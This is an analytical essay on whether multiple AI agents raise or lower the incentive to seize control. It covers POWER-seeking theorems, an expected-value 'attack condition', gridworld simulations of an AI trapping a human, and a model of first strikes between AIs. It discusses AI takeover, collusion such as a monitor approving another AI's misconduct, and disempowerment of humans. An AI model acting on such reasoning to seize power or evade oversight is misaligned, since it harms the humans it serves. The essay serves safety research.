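# Do populations of AI agents weaken or strengthen the incentive to seize control?

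## What an agent gains by seizing control, and how other agents change the sum

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals in the world. It has some model of its surroundings, compares plans by how well each would serve its goals, and carries out the best one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes the usual way to build one today. A user states an objective in plain language, a large language model drafts a plan, and the software around the model executes the steps and feeds the results back to it.

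A seizure of control is an attempt by one or more agents to gain power that others can no longer take back. It is an extreme form of control-seeking, which is behaviour that increases an agent's power over resources or other agents beyond what its task needs. For example, an agent that hoards computing time is control-seeking, but trying to lock its operators out of their machines permanently would be a seizure.

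Most of the older writing on this danger imagined a single very capable agent facing humanity. Other agents can weaken the incentive to seize control by blocking an attempt or punishing a failed one, but they can also strengthen it, because an agent that might be attacked has a reason to act first. To judge which effect is larger, we first need to know what the incentive consists of.

### Why power helps with so many goals

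Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it has no interest in survival as such. Money, energy, information and computing power are also useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012, arguing that attaining such things raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Critics have disputed whether this likely pursuit follows from the usefulness.

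Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the idea for a single agent. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Such a model has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent from state to state, and a reward attached to each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. Write V\*(s) for the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) for the reward of s itself. Their measure of power, which they write in capitals, is

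POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)] over many possible reward functions.

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot influence, and the factor in front keeps the sum finite. POWER therefore measures how well an agent starting in state s could do, on average, across the goals it might turn out to have.

In their running example, an agent at a fork can enter a shutdown state that it never leaves, a left-hand room, or a right-hand room. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down receives one state's reward forever, which averages 1/2. The right-hand room has two states and the agent can stay in either, so it can choose the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them, and its POWER there falls between 1/2 and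 2/3.

The theorem does not depend on that random draw. It applies to the set of reward functions made by taking any one reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. If going right opens every future that going left opens, once the states are relabelled, and perhaps some more, then at least as many functions in that set make going right optimal as make going left optimal. Shutdown is the extreme case because it leaves only one future, and for agents that maximise average reward over the long run, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but almost any other reward replaces the score, the best policy still tends to avoid immediate death, because a dead player stays on one final screen while a live one can reach thousands of other end states.

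The proof covers a single optimal agent in a finite, fully visible environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources to the detriment of others, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking tends to disempower other agents.

### How much such results predict

Tarsney gets a similar result without using the reinforcement learning framework. He measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another offers and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose it. But most real choices remove some options while adding others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

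His example has four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes picks A, because A guarantees one of them and B gives only a 5/6 chance. An agent that cares about only one outcome picks B, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3, so neither position is more powerful for agents in general.

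This problem doesn't apply to near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost anything can satisfy whatever goals it has, so most agents would sacrifice or risk a good deal for such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many powerful agents, like the human one, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous. He thinks the convergence result may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in such a world.

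Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He separates three claims that are often made together: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

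He has three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that resistance to shutdown explains why a hostile agent would be hard to stop, but not why it would be hostile. For the second, he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can wander forever but which it can never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most reward functions now send the agent into Dreamland, so either the danger is very easy to fix or the count depends on how somebody chose to draw the diagram. The third is that we learn little about the values training will actually give an agent by shuffling its values. There are far more ways to harm an old lady at a street crossing than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

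Dreamland seems to me hard to answer if the theorem is meant to predict behaviour. Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker, though. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it declined and gave the right moral reasons. A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it would act on a long task with real tools.

Tarsney, answering an earlier version of Thorstad's argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, says that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

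Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends convergence, concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. The size must come from the agent's particular situation.

### The attack condition

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether an AI has reason to seize power by comparing its best plan for taking power with its best plan that doesn't involve taking power. He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million. She would have to lie and steal to do it, and would live on the run afterwards. If she failed, she might be arrested. Her alternative is to keep her current job, which may be quite a good one.

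Four numbers carry the same comparison. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, W the value of winning (after subtracting whatever the agent dislikes about the means), L the value of the situation after a failure, and Q the value of not trying. The agent gains by attempting a seizure when

pW + (1 − p)L > Q.

This is the attack condition. As long as winning is better than failing, one can solve it for p and get a threshold:

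p\* = (Q − L) / (W − L).

The agent attacks if its chance of success is above p\* and holds back if it is below. An example can start with a single agent, for which winning is worth 100, failure 0 and not trying 60, and then add rivals.

| Situation | p | Q | Threshold p\* | Expected value of attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strong rivals | 0.8 | 60 | 0.6 | 80 | attacks |
| Rivals can resist | 0.4 | 60 | 0.6 | 40 | holds back |
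| Rivals can resist and may attack | 0.4 | 30 | 0.3 | 40 | attacks |

Rivals that can resist cut the chance of success in half, and the agent gives up the idea. Then it comes to expect that one of them may attack. Its own odds are no better than before and the prize is no bigger, but sitting still is now worth only 30, and a gamble worth 40 beats it. (Models of first strikes ask how strong that expectation has to be.)

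Other agents also change L and W. If rivals hunt down any agent that tries and fails, L drops. At L = −50, the threshold in the last row rises from 0.3 to about 0.53, and the agent holds back once more. But punishment deters only an agent that has something to lose. If the rivals would destroy it whether or not it attacked, Q falls towards L and the threshold falls towards zero. Carlsmith notes that a world damaged during a takeover is worth less to whoever takes it, and that an agent which needs allies with different values will probably end up with less for its own. If W halves to 50 while Q stays at 30 and L is 0, the threshold doubles to 0.6. An alliance on those terms is worth joining only if it raises the chance of success above 0.6.

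Rivals can also push Q up, since other agents are potential trading partners. Readers of Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, argued over how far this goes. One commenter held that an AI could get very rich through trade, compromise and law, so a takeover might not be worthwhile even if it were easy. He added that if powerful agents with different values always had reason to take over by force, history would contain far more attempts. Another commenter put the value of the peaceful alternative very close to zero, because he expected almost no overlap between an AI's values and human ones. Carlsmith thinks the historical record shows people leaving power alone largely when it is hard to get. Few of them set out to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also grants that where takeover is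 not very easy, there is no very clean argument for expecting an AI to attempt it, only a list of difficulties that grow more worrying as takeover gets easier. Neither commenter had a measurement of Q, and in the table the move from 60 to 30 is enough to reverse the choice.

The sum is much simpler for an agent with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. Its p is close to 1, so L hardly matters and the condition reduces to W > Q. Carlsmith points out that such an agent would also have many routes to power and could pick one that avoids means it dislikes. Much of the classic case for expecting a takeover assumes an agent in this position. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would have such a lead if AI abilities jump quickly. He also thinks this is far from obvious, because somewhat weaker AIs would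 already be working on security and monitoring, and competing projects would be advancing too. If rivals remove the advantage, all four terms matter again.

### One agent's incentive, anyone's attempt, and what happens to humans

In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. The outcome is unipolar if one agent ends up able to overrule all the others, and multipolar if several keep enough power to resist one another. The number of running programs does not settle which outcome has occurred. Carlsmith counts every copy of a model as a separate AI, but copies are likely to share long-term goals, and a thousand copies that want the same thing may act as one power. They may also act separately, since each copy could want power for itself.

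The attack condition concerns a single agent's incentive. The chance that at least one agent in a population attempts a seizure can rise even as each agent's incentive falls. Suppose a lone agent has a 10 per cent chance of attempting a seizure, and competition lowers this to 5 per cent for each of twenty agents. If the agents decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance stays at 5 per cent, but any attempt involves all twenty. An attempt by all twenty is also much more likely to succeed than an attempt by one agent that the other nineteen resist.

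Two AI systems could hold each other in check indefinitely while humans have no say in anything. Carlsmith describes how humans might lose control without any single AI gaining all of it. In his example, company A's best model goes rogue, people turn to company B's model for help, and that model then goes rogue for its own reasons. He calls this uncoordinated power-seeking and distinguishes it from the coordinated kind, in which, for instance, a monitoring AI knowingly approves another AI's bad behaviour. Both kinds bear directly on his hope of avoiding a single dominant AI, because that hope depends on the work of other powerful AIs.

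Both scenarios also require more to go wrong than a takeover by one agent does. Several AIs have to be misaligned instead of one. For a coordinated seizure, they must also be able to cooperate and must prefer a deal among themselves to one that leaves humans a real share of power. For an uncoordinated loss of control, they must all go rogue within the same period, and the longer that period is, the more chance people have to catch and correct one failure before the next begins.

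## Whether one agent's power comes at another's expense

Two farmers beside a full river can each take all the water they want, but in a drought, any water one takes leaves less for the other. A capable agent has far more reason to seize control when power is similarly scarce, because whatever power other agents hold reduces its own. Researchers have studied whether agents with different goals are in this situation by default, using proofs for directly opposed goals and simulations for unrelated ones.

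### POWER in a game with several players

For a single agent that makes just one choice and then collects a reward, the formula for POWER shrinks to

POWER = the average, over possible reward functions, of the highest reward that any action brings.

With random rewards between 0 and 1, three actions give a POWER of 3/4 and nine give 9/10, against 2/3 for two.

When other agents are present, the reward for an action also depends on what they do. Stavrianos, who worked on this in 2021 with Alexander Turner as his mentor, gives the example of a team project. You can get the best result the project allows if your teammates do whatever you ask, but you get the worst if they sabotage you. Most teammates are somewhere in between because their aims partly overlap with yours. So we can't say how much POWER you have until we know how the others will act.

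He sets this up as a Bayesian game. Each player privately receives a goal, drawn from a distribution that everybody knows. All players then choose actions at the same time, and each gets a reward that depends on its own goal and on everyone's actions. A player's strategy is a rule that assigns an action, or a random mix of actions, to every goal the player might have. Write σ for the full list of strategies, and f(t, a) for the reward that player i can expect from action a if its goal is t and everyone else follows σ. Then

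POWER(i, σ) = the average over goals t of [the maximum over actions a of f(t, a)].

Player i's own strategy does not appear on the right-hand side, because POWER measures what a player could get, not what she is getting. A grandmaster playing carelessly against a beginner therefore still has the POWER to win. If she starts to concentrate, the beginner's POWER falls and hers stays the same.

### The constant-sum theorem

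A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same number c whatever they do and whatever their goals are. If c is 0, the game is zero-sum, like chess scored as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only its own. Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and that it equals c only at a Nash equilibrium.

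The proof is short. Let U(i) be the reward that player i actually gets, on average, when everyone follows σ.

1. Whatever its goal, a player's best action brings at least as much as the mix of actions it really uses, since an average can't exceed its largest member.
2. Averaging over goals, POWER(i, σ) is at least U(i).
3. Add this up over all players. Total POWER is at least the total of the U(i), and that total is c, because the rewards add up to c in every single outcome.
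4. Total POWER can equal c only if no player has a gap between its POWER and its U(i). Every player must then be playing a best response for every goal it might have, which is what a Nash equilibrium is.

Total POWER therefore exceeds c by the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Game theorists already use this sum to measure how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium, so the new part was interpreting it in terms of power. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls the same measure NashD.

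Matching pennies illustrates the theorem. Two players each put down a coin. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ. Each player has a single goal, so its POWER is the best average payoff it could get against its opponent's strategy.

| Matcher plays | Other player plays | Matcher's POWER | Other player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always heads | always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
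| always heads | always tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| always heads | a fair toss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a fair toss | a fair toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both always play heads, the matcher wins every round. The other player could win every round instead by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. This sum counts the same prize twice, since they can't both win. In equilibrium, both toss their coins fairly and neither can change its average payoff from 0, so the sum is 0.

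Stavrianos explains the general pattern this way: as your strategy improves, other players lose the power to capitalise on your mistakes. He concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. The table suggests a qualification. A player who switches from heads to tails against an opponent who always plays heads goes from losing every round to winning every round, which is surely better play, yet the sum stays at 2, because "always tails" is just as easy to exploit as "always heads". Total POWER falls only when players become harder to exploit, and an agent can get very good at beating weak opponents without doing so. (Stavrianos himself writes that the dynamic needs more work.)

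Two bad players also have more POWER between them than two good ones. This may seem odd, because their payoffs still add up to 0 and neither is better off. Defining power as what a player can secure against everyone else's best efforts would avoid the oddity, since in matching pennies that amount is 0 for both players, however badly the opponent plays. But that definition would treat careless and careful rivals alike, and in the attack condition the chance of success p depends on how well rivals actually defend themselves. POWER is therefore the more useful measure here, even though it double counts.

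### What the theorem takes for granted

Suppose three equally skilled agents share a fixed stock of computing time, worth 100 in total, and each cares only about its own share. If one agent reaches a position that raises its POWER from 30 to 50, the combined POWER of the other two falls from 70 to 50. Stavrianos calls this trade-off power-scarcity.

The conflict in this example comes from the premise that the game is constant-sum, which means no outcome is better or worse for the players as a group. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof hold in any game, so total POWER is always what the players actually receive plus what each could gain by changing its strategy alone. Fighting can shrink what they receive by destroying things, and trade can increase it. These effects moved W and Q in the attack condition, but the constant-sum assumption rules them out. So the theorem describes agents that are already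 in the drought, and gives no reason to think that agents with different goals will end up there.

The opposite extreme is a game in which all players receive the same reward. Stavrianos suspects that each player then has as much POWER as it could have, and hoped to find a scale running from one extreme to the other. But even with shared rewards, the players also need to coordinate. Suppose two agents each get 2 if they meet at the library, 1 if they meet at the station, and nothing if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the station, neither can get more than 1, although they want the same thing. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) makes the general point that one can treat a game with shared rewards as a single agent's problem if a central planner picks everyone's actions, but not if the agents choose separately, because they may fail to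 settle on the same plan.

When Turner republished Stavrianos's post on his own site, he added a warning that it treats reward functions as specifying goals. He now considers this a misconception about training, because reward changes an AI's internal workings and need not become what the AI wants. The theorem still holds for players who maximise some reward, but we can't apply it to a trained system by assuming that the system's goal is the reward it was trained on.

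### A frozen human and an AI that learns

Most pairs of agents have goals that are neither opposed nor identical. Independent goals, where knowing one agent's goal doesn't help predict the other's, are probably a better starting point for an AI that nobody has taken special care to align. Harris and simonsdsuo (a forum username) simulated this case in *Instrumental convergence* (2022). They used gridworlds, small boards on which agents move from cell to cell, with one agent standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI.

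They trained the agents in a fixed order:

1. They drew many reward functions for the human. For each one the human learned the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing moves, in a world where the AI only moved at random.
2. They froze the human's policies and trained the AI against them, so that for every pair of reward functions the AI learned the best response to a human who never changes.
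3. They computed both agents' POWER at every state of the board. For the AI this is how well its best response does on average. For the human it is how well the old, frozen policy does with the trained AI now on the board.

The order reflects an assumption that the AI learns much faster than the human. Evolution is so slow that it seems to stand still to humans, and humans might seem just as still to an AI that learns at electronic speed. The order also avoids a technical problem. If both agents had to play optimally against each other, one would have to compute POWER at a Nash equilibrium, and many games have several equilibria with different payoffs. Freezing the human's plan yields a single answer. But the human's number is then the value of an outdated plan, and it isn't POWER in Stavrianos's sense because the human might have done better with a new one.

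On a 3×3 board, the human and the AI can each stand on any of nine cells, which makes 81 joint states. Each agent's reward in each joint state is a random number between 0 and 1. Harris and simonsdsuo then measured the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's POWER across these states. A correlation of 1 means that the two agents value positions exactly alike, and a negative correlation means that positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other.

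When both agents had identical reward functions, the correlation was necessarily 1. The human then did best with the AI in the centre of the board, where the AI had the most freedom to move. The human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than with their positions reversed (0.914), because a more capable agent with the same goals makes better use of the centre.

When the goals were independent, the correlation was about −0.5. The human still did best in the centre, but now its POWER fell as the AI's options grew. Harris and simonsdsuo call this instrumental misalignment-by-default, meaning that the agents conflict over positions even though their final goals are unrelated.

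They also asked how much agreement would remove the conflict. With some probability they gave both agents the same reward function, and otherwise gave them unrelated ones. That probability is also the correlation between the agents' goals. The POWER correlation rose steadily with the goal correlation and crossed zero when the latter was about 0.2. This threshold depends heavily on how the goals were mixed, so 0.2 can't be used as a safety margin in other settings.

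With independent goals, the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood, which matters more for the incentive to seize control than the headline number does. Harris and simonsdsuo think the human's position made so little difference because the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly from anywhere. Although the human lost when the AI had more options, the AI gained next to nothing when the human had fewer, so it had almost no reason to confine the human.

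### The corridor

That changed in a larger world where the agents could get in each other's way. Harris and simonsdsuo built a maze with 31 open cells and ran it under two rules. One lets agents pass through each other and share a cell. The other, the no-overlap rule, forbids this, so an agent standing in a corridor blocks it. They also set the discount factor γ to either 0.1, where an agent cares about little beyond its next move, or 0.99, where a reward a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third of its value. All four versions used independent goals.

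| Agents | POWER correlation, overlap allowed | POWER correlation, no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the ability to block each other made the conflict milder. This shows in two positions where the human stands on the same cell, but the AI is either right beside it in a corridor or further off at a junction. When the agents could overlap, the human had more POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.680 against 0.653), because an AI in a corridor has fewer moves. When they could not overlap, the human had more POWER with the AI at the junction (0.651 against 0.640), because an adjacent AI takes away one of the human's moves. Being adjacent reduces the AI's POWER in the same way, so both agents have a reason to keep their distance, and that shared interest pulls the correlation up towards zero.

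Far-sighted agents showed the opposite effect, and the cause was one dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. If the human is inside it and the AI is close enough to reach the exit first, the AI can trap the human. The human's POWER was much lower in the two cells where this could happen, and the AI's POWER was highest in those same states. Presumably the AI gains because its reward depends on the human's position as well as its own, so a human who can't leave is less able to disrupt its plans.

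When Harris and simonsdsuo raised the discount factor, they were surprised to see signs of the blocking option appear fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9. They report this as an anecdote and do not show the data. If the result holds up, tests of weaker agents may not predict how stronger ones behave, because an agent with a slightly shorter horizon would have shown no interest in the corridor.

Blocking is the closest behavior in these experiments to seizing control. It takes away another agent's options while the blocker stays in place, and the AI benefits from it without disliking the human. It required both physical contact and a long horizon.

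### How far the simulations reach

Harris and simonsdsuo call their findings existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and they published only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. Several features of the set-up also make conflict more likely.

The experiments make the AI dominant by design, because it learns last, against an opponent who can't adapt. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when those agents are frozen but wrong when all of them are learning at once. A human who could adapt might stay out of the dead end, or block the AI in return. The experiments therefore apply to an agent that is already far more powerful than its opponent, and provide very little evidence about several AI systems of similar strength, the case where rivals are supposed to restrain one another.

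The rewards matter even more, because each agent's reward depends on the positions of both agents. Although the agents' goals are statistically independent, the human faces a new set of rewards whenever the AI moves to a new cell. If each agent cared only about its own cell and the agents could pass through each other, the human's POWER would depend only on the human's position and the AI's only on the AI's. The correlation across all 81 joint states of the small board would then be exactly zero. So independent goals are not enough to produce the −0.5, and each agent must also affect things the other cares about. In a crowded world with shared resources they probably would, but the experiments assume this and don't test it.

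Correlation is also a crude measure of whether two agents want the same thing, as Harris and simonsdsuo recognise. For example, a human might value a hundred outcomes at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, while an AI gives ninety-nine of them the same values but puts 100 on the one the human values at 0. The correlation between their goals is 0.94, far above the 0.2 that removed the conflict on the small board. Yet an AI powerful enough to bring about its favourite outcome would choose the one the human values least.

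*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which an AI assistant helps one person, the user, on a 5×5 board while a third party, the bystander, pursues their own goals. The bystander's empowerment is how strongly their actions over the next three steps influence where things end up. In some layouts, the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The share of such layouts ranged from 27% to 96% across four sets of a hundred random layouts.

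The highest and lowest rates came from the same layouts, with an assistant that could move any box on the board and freeze the bystander for three steps. When it tried to infer the user's goal and help with that, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, often by freezing the bystander whenever they moved near the user. When it tried instead to maximise the user's own empowerment, the rate was 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant gained little by stopping the bystander because it already expected them to move at random when it estimated the user's future options. Their definition counts any drop in empowerment as disempowerment, so the rates near 50% in some other conditions are not very informative. The gap between 27% and 96% is informative because only the objective differed. How scarce power is depends partly on what an agent is trying to do, which designers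 can influence.

In the first attempted remedy, the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. As in the maze, the simulated people followed fixed rules and never learned to resist.

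### Training agents to limit each other's power

In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) addressed the related problem that a team of agents that cares only about output may organise itself so that any one member could make the whole team fail, just as an efficient assembly line stops if one worker stops. They wanted agents to give up a little output to become less vulnerable to one another, whether the threat is a breakdown, an attack or a teammate whose goals have changed.

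They define the power of agent j over agent i as the damage that j could do in one move:

power of j over i = (what i can expect if everyone acts as usual) − (what i can expect if j makes the move that is worst for i, and everyone then goes back to normal).

Agent j's power over agent i is a different quantity from POWER, which measures what an agent could achieve for itself. It depends on how much j's choice changes i's outcome, so j has no power over i if every action open to j would take ten points from i.

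Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others hold over it, averaged over the others if there are several. A higher λ means the agent gives more weight to safety. In the simplest example, two players who both choose X get 3 each, but either could switch to an attacking move that leaves the other with nothing. A player who chooses Y is sure to get 2. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is still worth 2, so a player should prefer Y once λ is above 1/3.

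The penalty has to apply in every situation, including ones that should never arise. If the agents weighed it only at the start, their best plan might be to work separately. But once one of them had misbehaved, the penalty would no longer count, and they would go back to the assembly line, trusting their teammates most just after one had failed.

Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary finite games, does not apply directly here because the penalty makes an agent's payoff depend on the strategies as well as the moves. Li and Dennis therefore built a second game in which an adversary takes over one teammate for a single step, with a probability set by λ. They showed that an agent's expected reward in that game equals its penalised reward in the original. Nash's theorem covers the second game, so the original has an equilibrium too.

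The construction also suggested a training method, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), in which an adversary takes over a teammate's move with a small probability at each step and the agent learns from what follows. A second method, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), calculates at each step how much damage the worst move would have done and subtracts λ times that amount from the agent's reward. SBPR is simpler, but if λ is tiny, the adversary almost never appears and the agent has little to learn from. PRIM doesn't have this problem, but it needs a simulator that can go back and try a different move.

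The main test was a version of the video game Overcooked. One cook can fetch only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a pot in the middle of the kitchen, and each has a private pot further away. An assembly line at the shared pot makes 7 soups in the time allowed. If one cook uses the shared pot and the other a private one, they make 9, but the cook who walks past the shared pot can spoil a soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make 8, and neither can affect the other's soup. In a more dangerous version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion that deducts 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.25 in the ordinary kitchen and 0.0001 in the explosive one. The figures are averages over five runs.

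| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over cook 1 | Power over cook 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive | task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosive | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, PRIM and SBPR both cut the cooks' power over each other by roughly half or more, and both lowered the task reward by about 10%. In the explosive kitchen, only PRIM worked, with about the same loss of reward. SBPR kept the full reward there because its cooks continued to take the risk. When Li and Dennis replaced SBPR's learned adversary with one that always interfered, the cooks became much safer, but their reward fell to about 65.

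An AI agent has less to gain by turning on a team organised like this, because one defector can take or wreck less. This makes W smaller in the attack condition. But the measure covers one bad move followed by a return to normal, whereas a seizure of control would be a long campaign. All the tests also used agents with a shared reward, so none had a reason to harm a teammate.

The penalty could backfire with selfish agents, because each agent is penalized for the power others hold over it but not for the power it holds over them. In the kitchen, agents can reduce the penalty only by working apart. If an agent could lock its teammate out of the kitchen, this control-seeking move would reduce its penalty just as effectively. Li and Dennis also proved their equilibrium result for games with conflicting interests, but ran no experiments on such games.

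Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024) later applied the idea to messages in *The Power in Communication*. They measured how much worse an agent would do if a teammate sent the most damaging message possible, and penalised the agent for that dependence. They noted the same trade-off, since an agent that relies less on its teammates may also achieve less. The penalty also works only if the agent has another workable way to do the job.

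One could also reward an AI for the power humans have, instead of penalising agents for the power they hold over one another. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes such an objective. It measures a person's power by the number of goals that person could reliably attain, on a logarithmic scale, so someone who can attain any of 8 goals for certain has 3 bits of power and someone who can attain any of 32 has 5. It then combines people's scores using a formula that favours equality. With one natural setting of the formula, two people with 3 bits each give a total score of 2, while one person with 5 bits and another with 1 give only about 0.9. An assistant with this objective would have a reason not to freeze the bystander.

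The proposal is theoretical so far and relies on the AI having a good model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham also expect an AI with this objective to protect itself, as well as humans, from harm and disempowerment, since it can't empower anyone once it has lost its own abilities. Two such AIs that disagreed about what people can do could still compete for control.

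## When striking first pays

An agent that could gain by seizing control has to decide when to move. It could strike early, when its rivals may not have protected themselves yet, or wait and perhaps grow stronger. But its rivals may also grow stronger in that time, and one of them could strike first.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the contest between two powerful AI agents as a race between one agent's attack and the other's defence. By an attack they mean any action that permanently disempowers an agent that has no defence ready. A finished defence always holds. Each agent first goes through a takeoff, which ends once it is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. Three other durations matter:

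- lag time, which is how much later the second agent begins its takeoff
- attack time, which is how long an agent needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time, which is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence

In the simplest version, the first agent attacks as soon as it can and the second defends as soon as it can.

1. Counting from the start of the first agent's takeoff, its attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time.
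2. The second agent starts late, so its defence is ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time.
3. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out. The first agent therefore prevails if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

The second agent has to make up its lag as well as build its defence, so it can lose even when defending is much quicker than attacking. If attacking is quicker, the second agent loses no matter how small its lag is.

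In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, attack time is 100, defence time is 50 and lag time is 51. If the unit is days, counted from the end of the first agent's takeoff, the attack comes on day 100, and the second agent's defence would have been ready on day 101. They then suppose that both agents have fewer resources, so attacking and defending each take 50% longer. The attack comes on day 150, but the defence is ready on day 126 (51 + 75), and the second agent survives.

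A much smaller slowdown, of just over 2%, would have been enough to save the second agent. If attacking and defending both take k times as long, the agent survives when the difference between them, k × (100 − 50) days, is more than the 51-day lag. The slowdown helps only because attacking takes longer than defending here and the lag stays the same. If scarce resources also stretched the lag by half, the defence would be ready on day 151.5, after the attack finished on day 150.

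Nick Bostrom had argued that the shape of the takeoff matters too. In his example, two projects are six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader is then superintelligent three months before its rival's AI does most of the work of improving itself. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference, because a finished defence stops any attacker, however capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that it would matter again if success depended on how the two agents' abilities compared.

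### How long the lags and preparations might be

The leader wins whenever the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time, so the combined probability of these cases is a lower limit on its chance of winning, even without exact values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine somebody who expects a lag of months but attack and defence times of days, and who might put that probability at 92%. In another of their examples, the average lag is 15, the average attack time 30 and the average defence time 3, with some spread around each, and the leader's chance is only about 0.3%.

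Their case for expecting defence to be slow comes from research on cybersecurity, since AI agents might fight largely by hacking. If the attacker and the defender can each find one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same one. With ten flaws that are equally easy to find, the chance of that is 10%. More effort can eventually tip the balance towards defence, because a defender that has fixed every flaw leaves nothing to exploit. But this can take a lot of effort. If each side finds five of the ten flaws at random, the defender is safe only if they find the same five, which has a chance of 1 in 252. At nine flaws each the chance is back to 1 in 10, and only at ten is the defender certain to be safe. (Two sides using the same AI model would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender.)

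The studies that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite date from 2005 to 2019, and one of them casts doubt on the attackers' advantage. They predate AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws on their own, so they are a poor guide to the balance between attack and defense at the end of 2026. But AI could help the leader even if it speeds up both equally. Suppose attacking and defending become ten times faster in the first example, while the lag stays at 51 days. The attack then comes on day 10, well before the second agent completes its takeoff on day 51.

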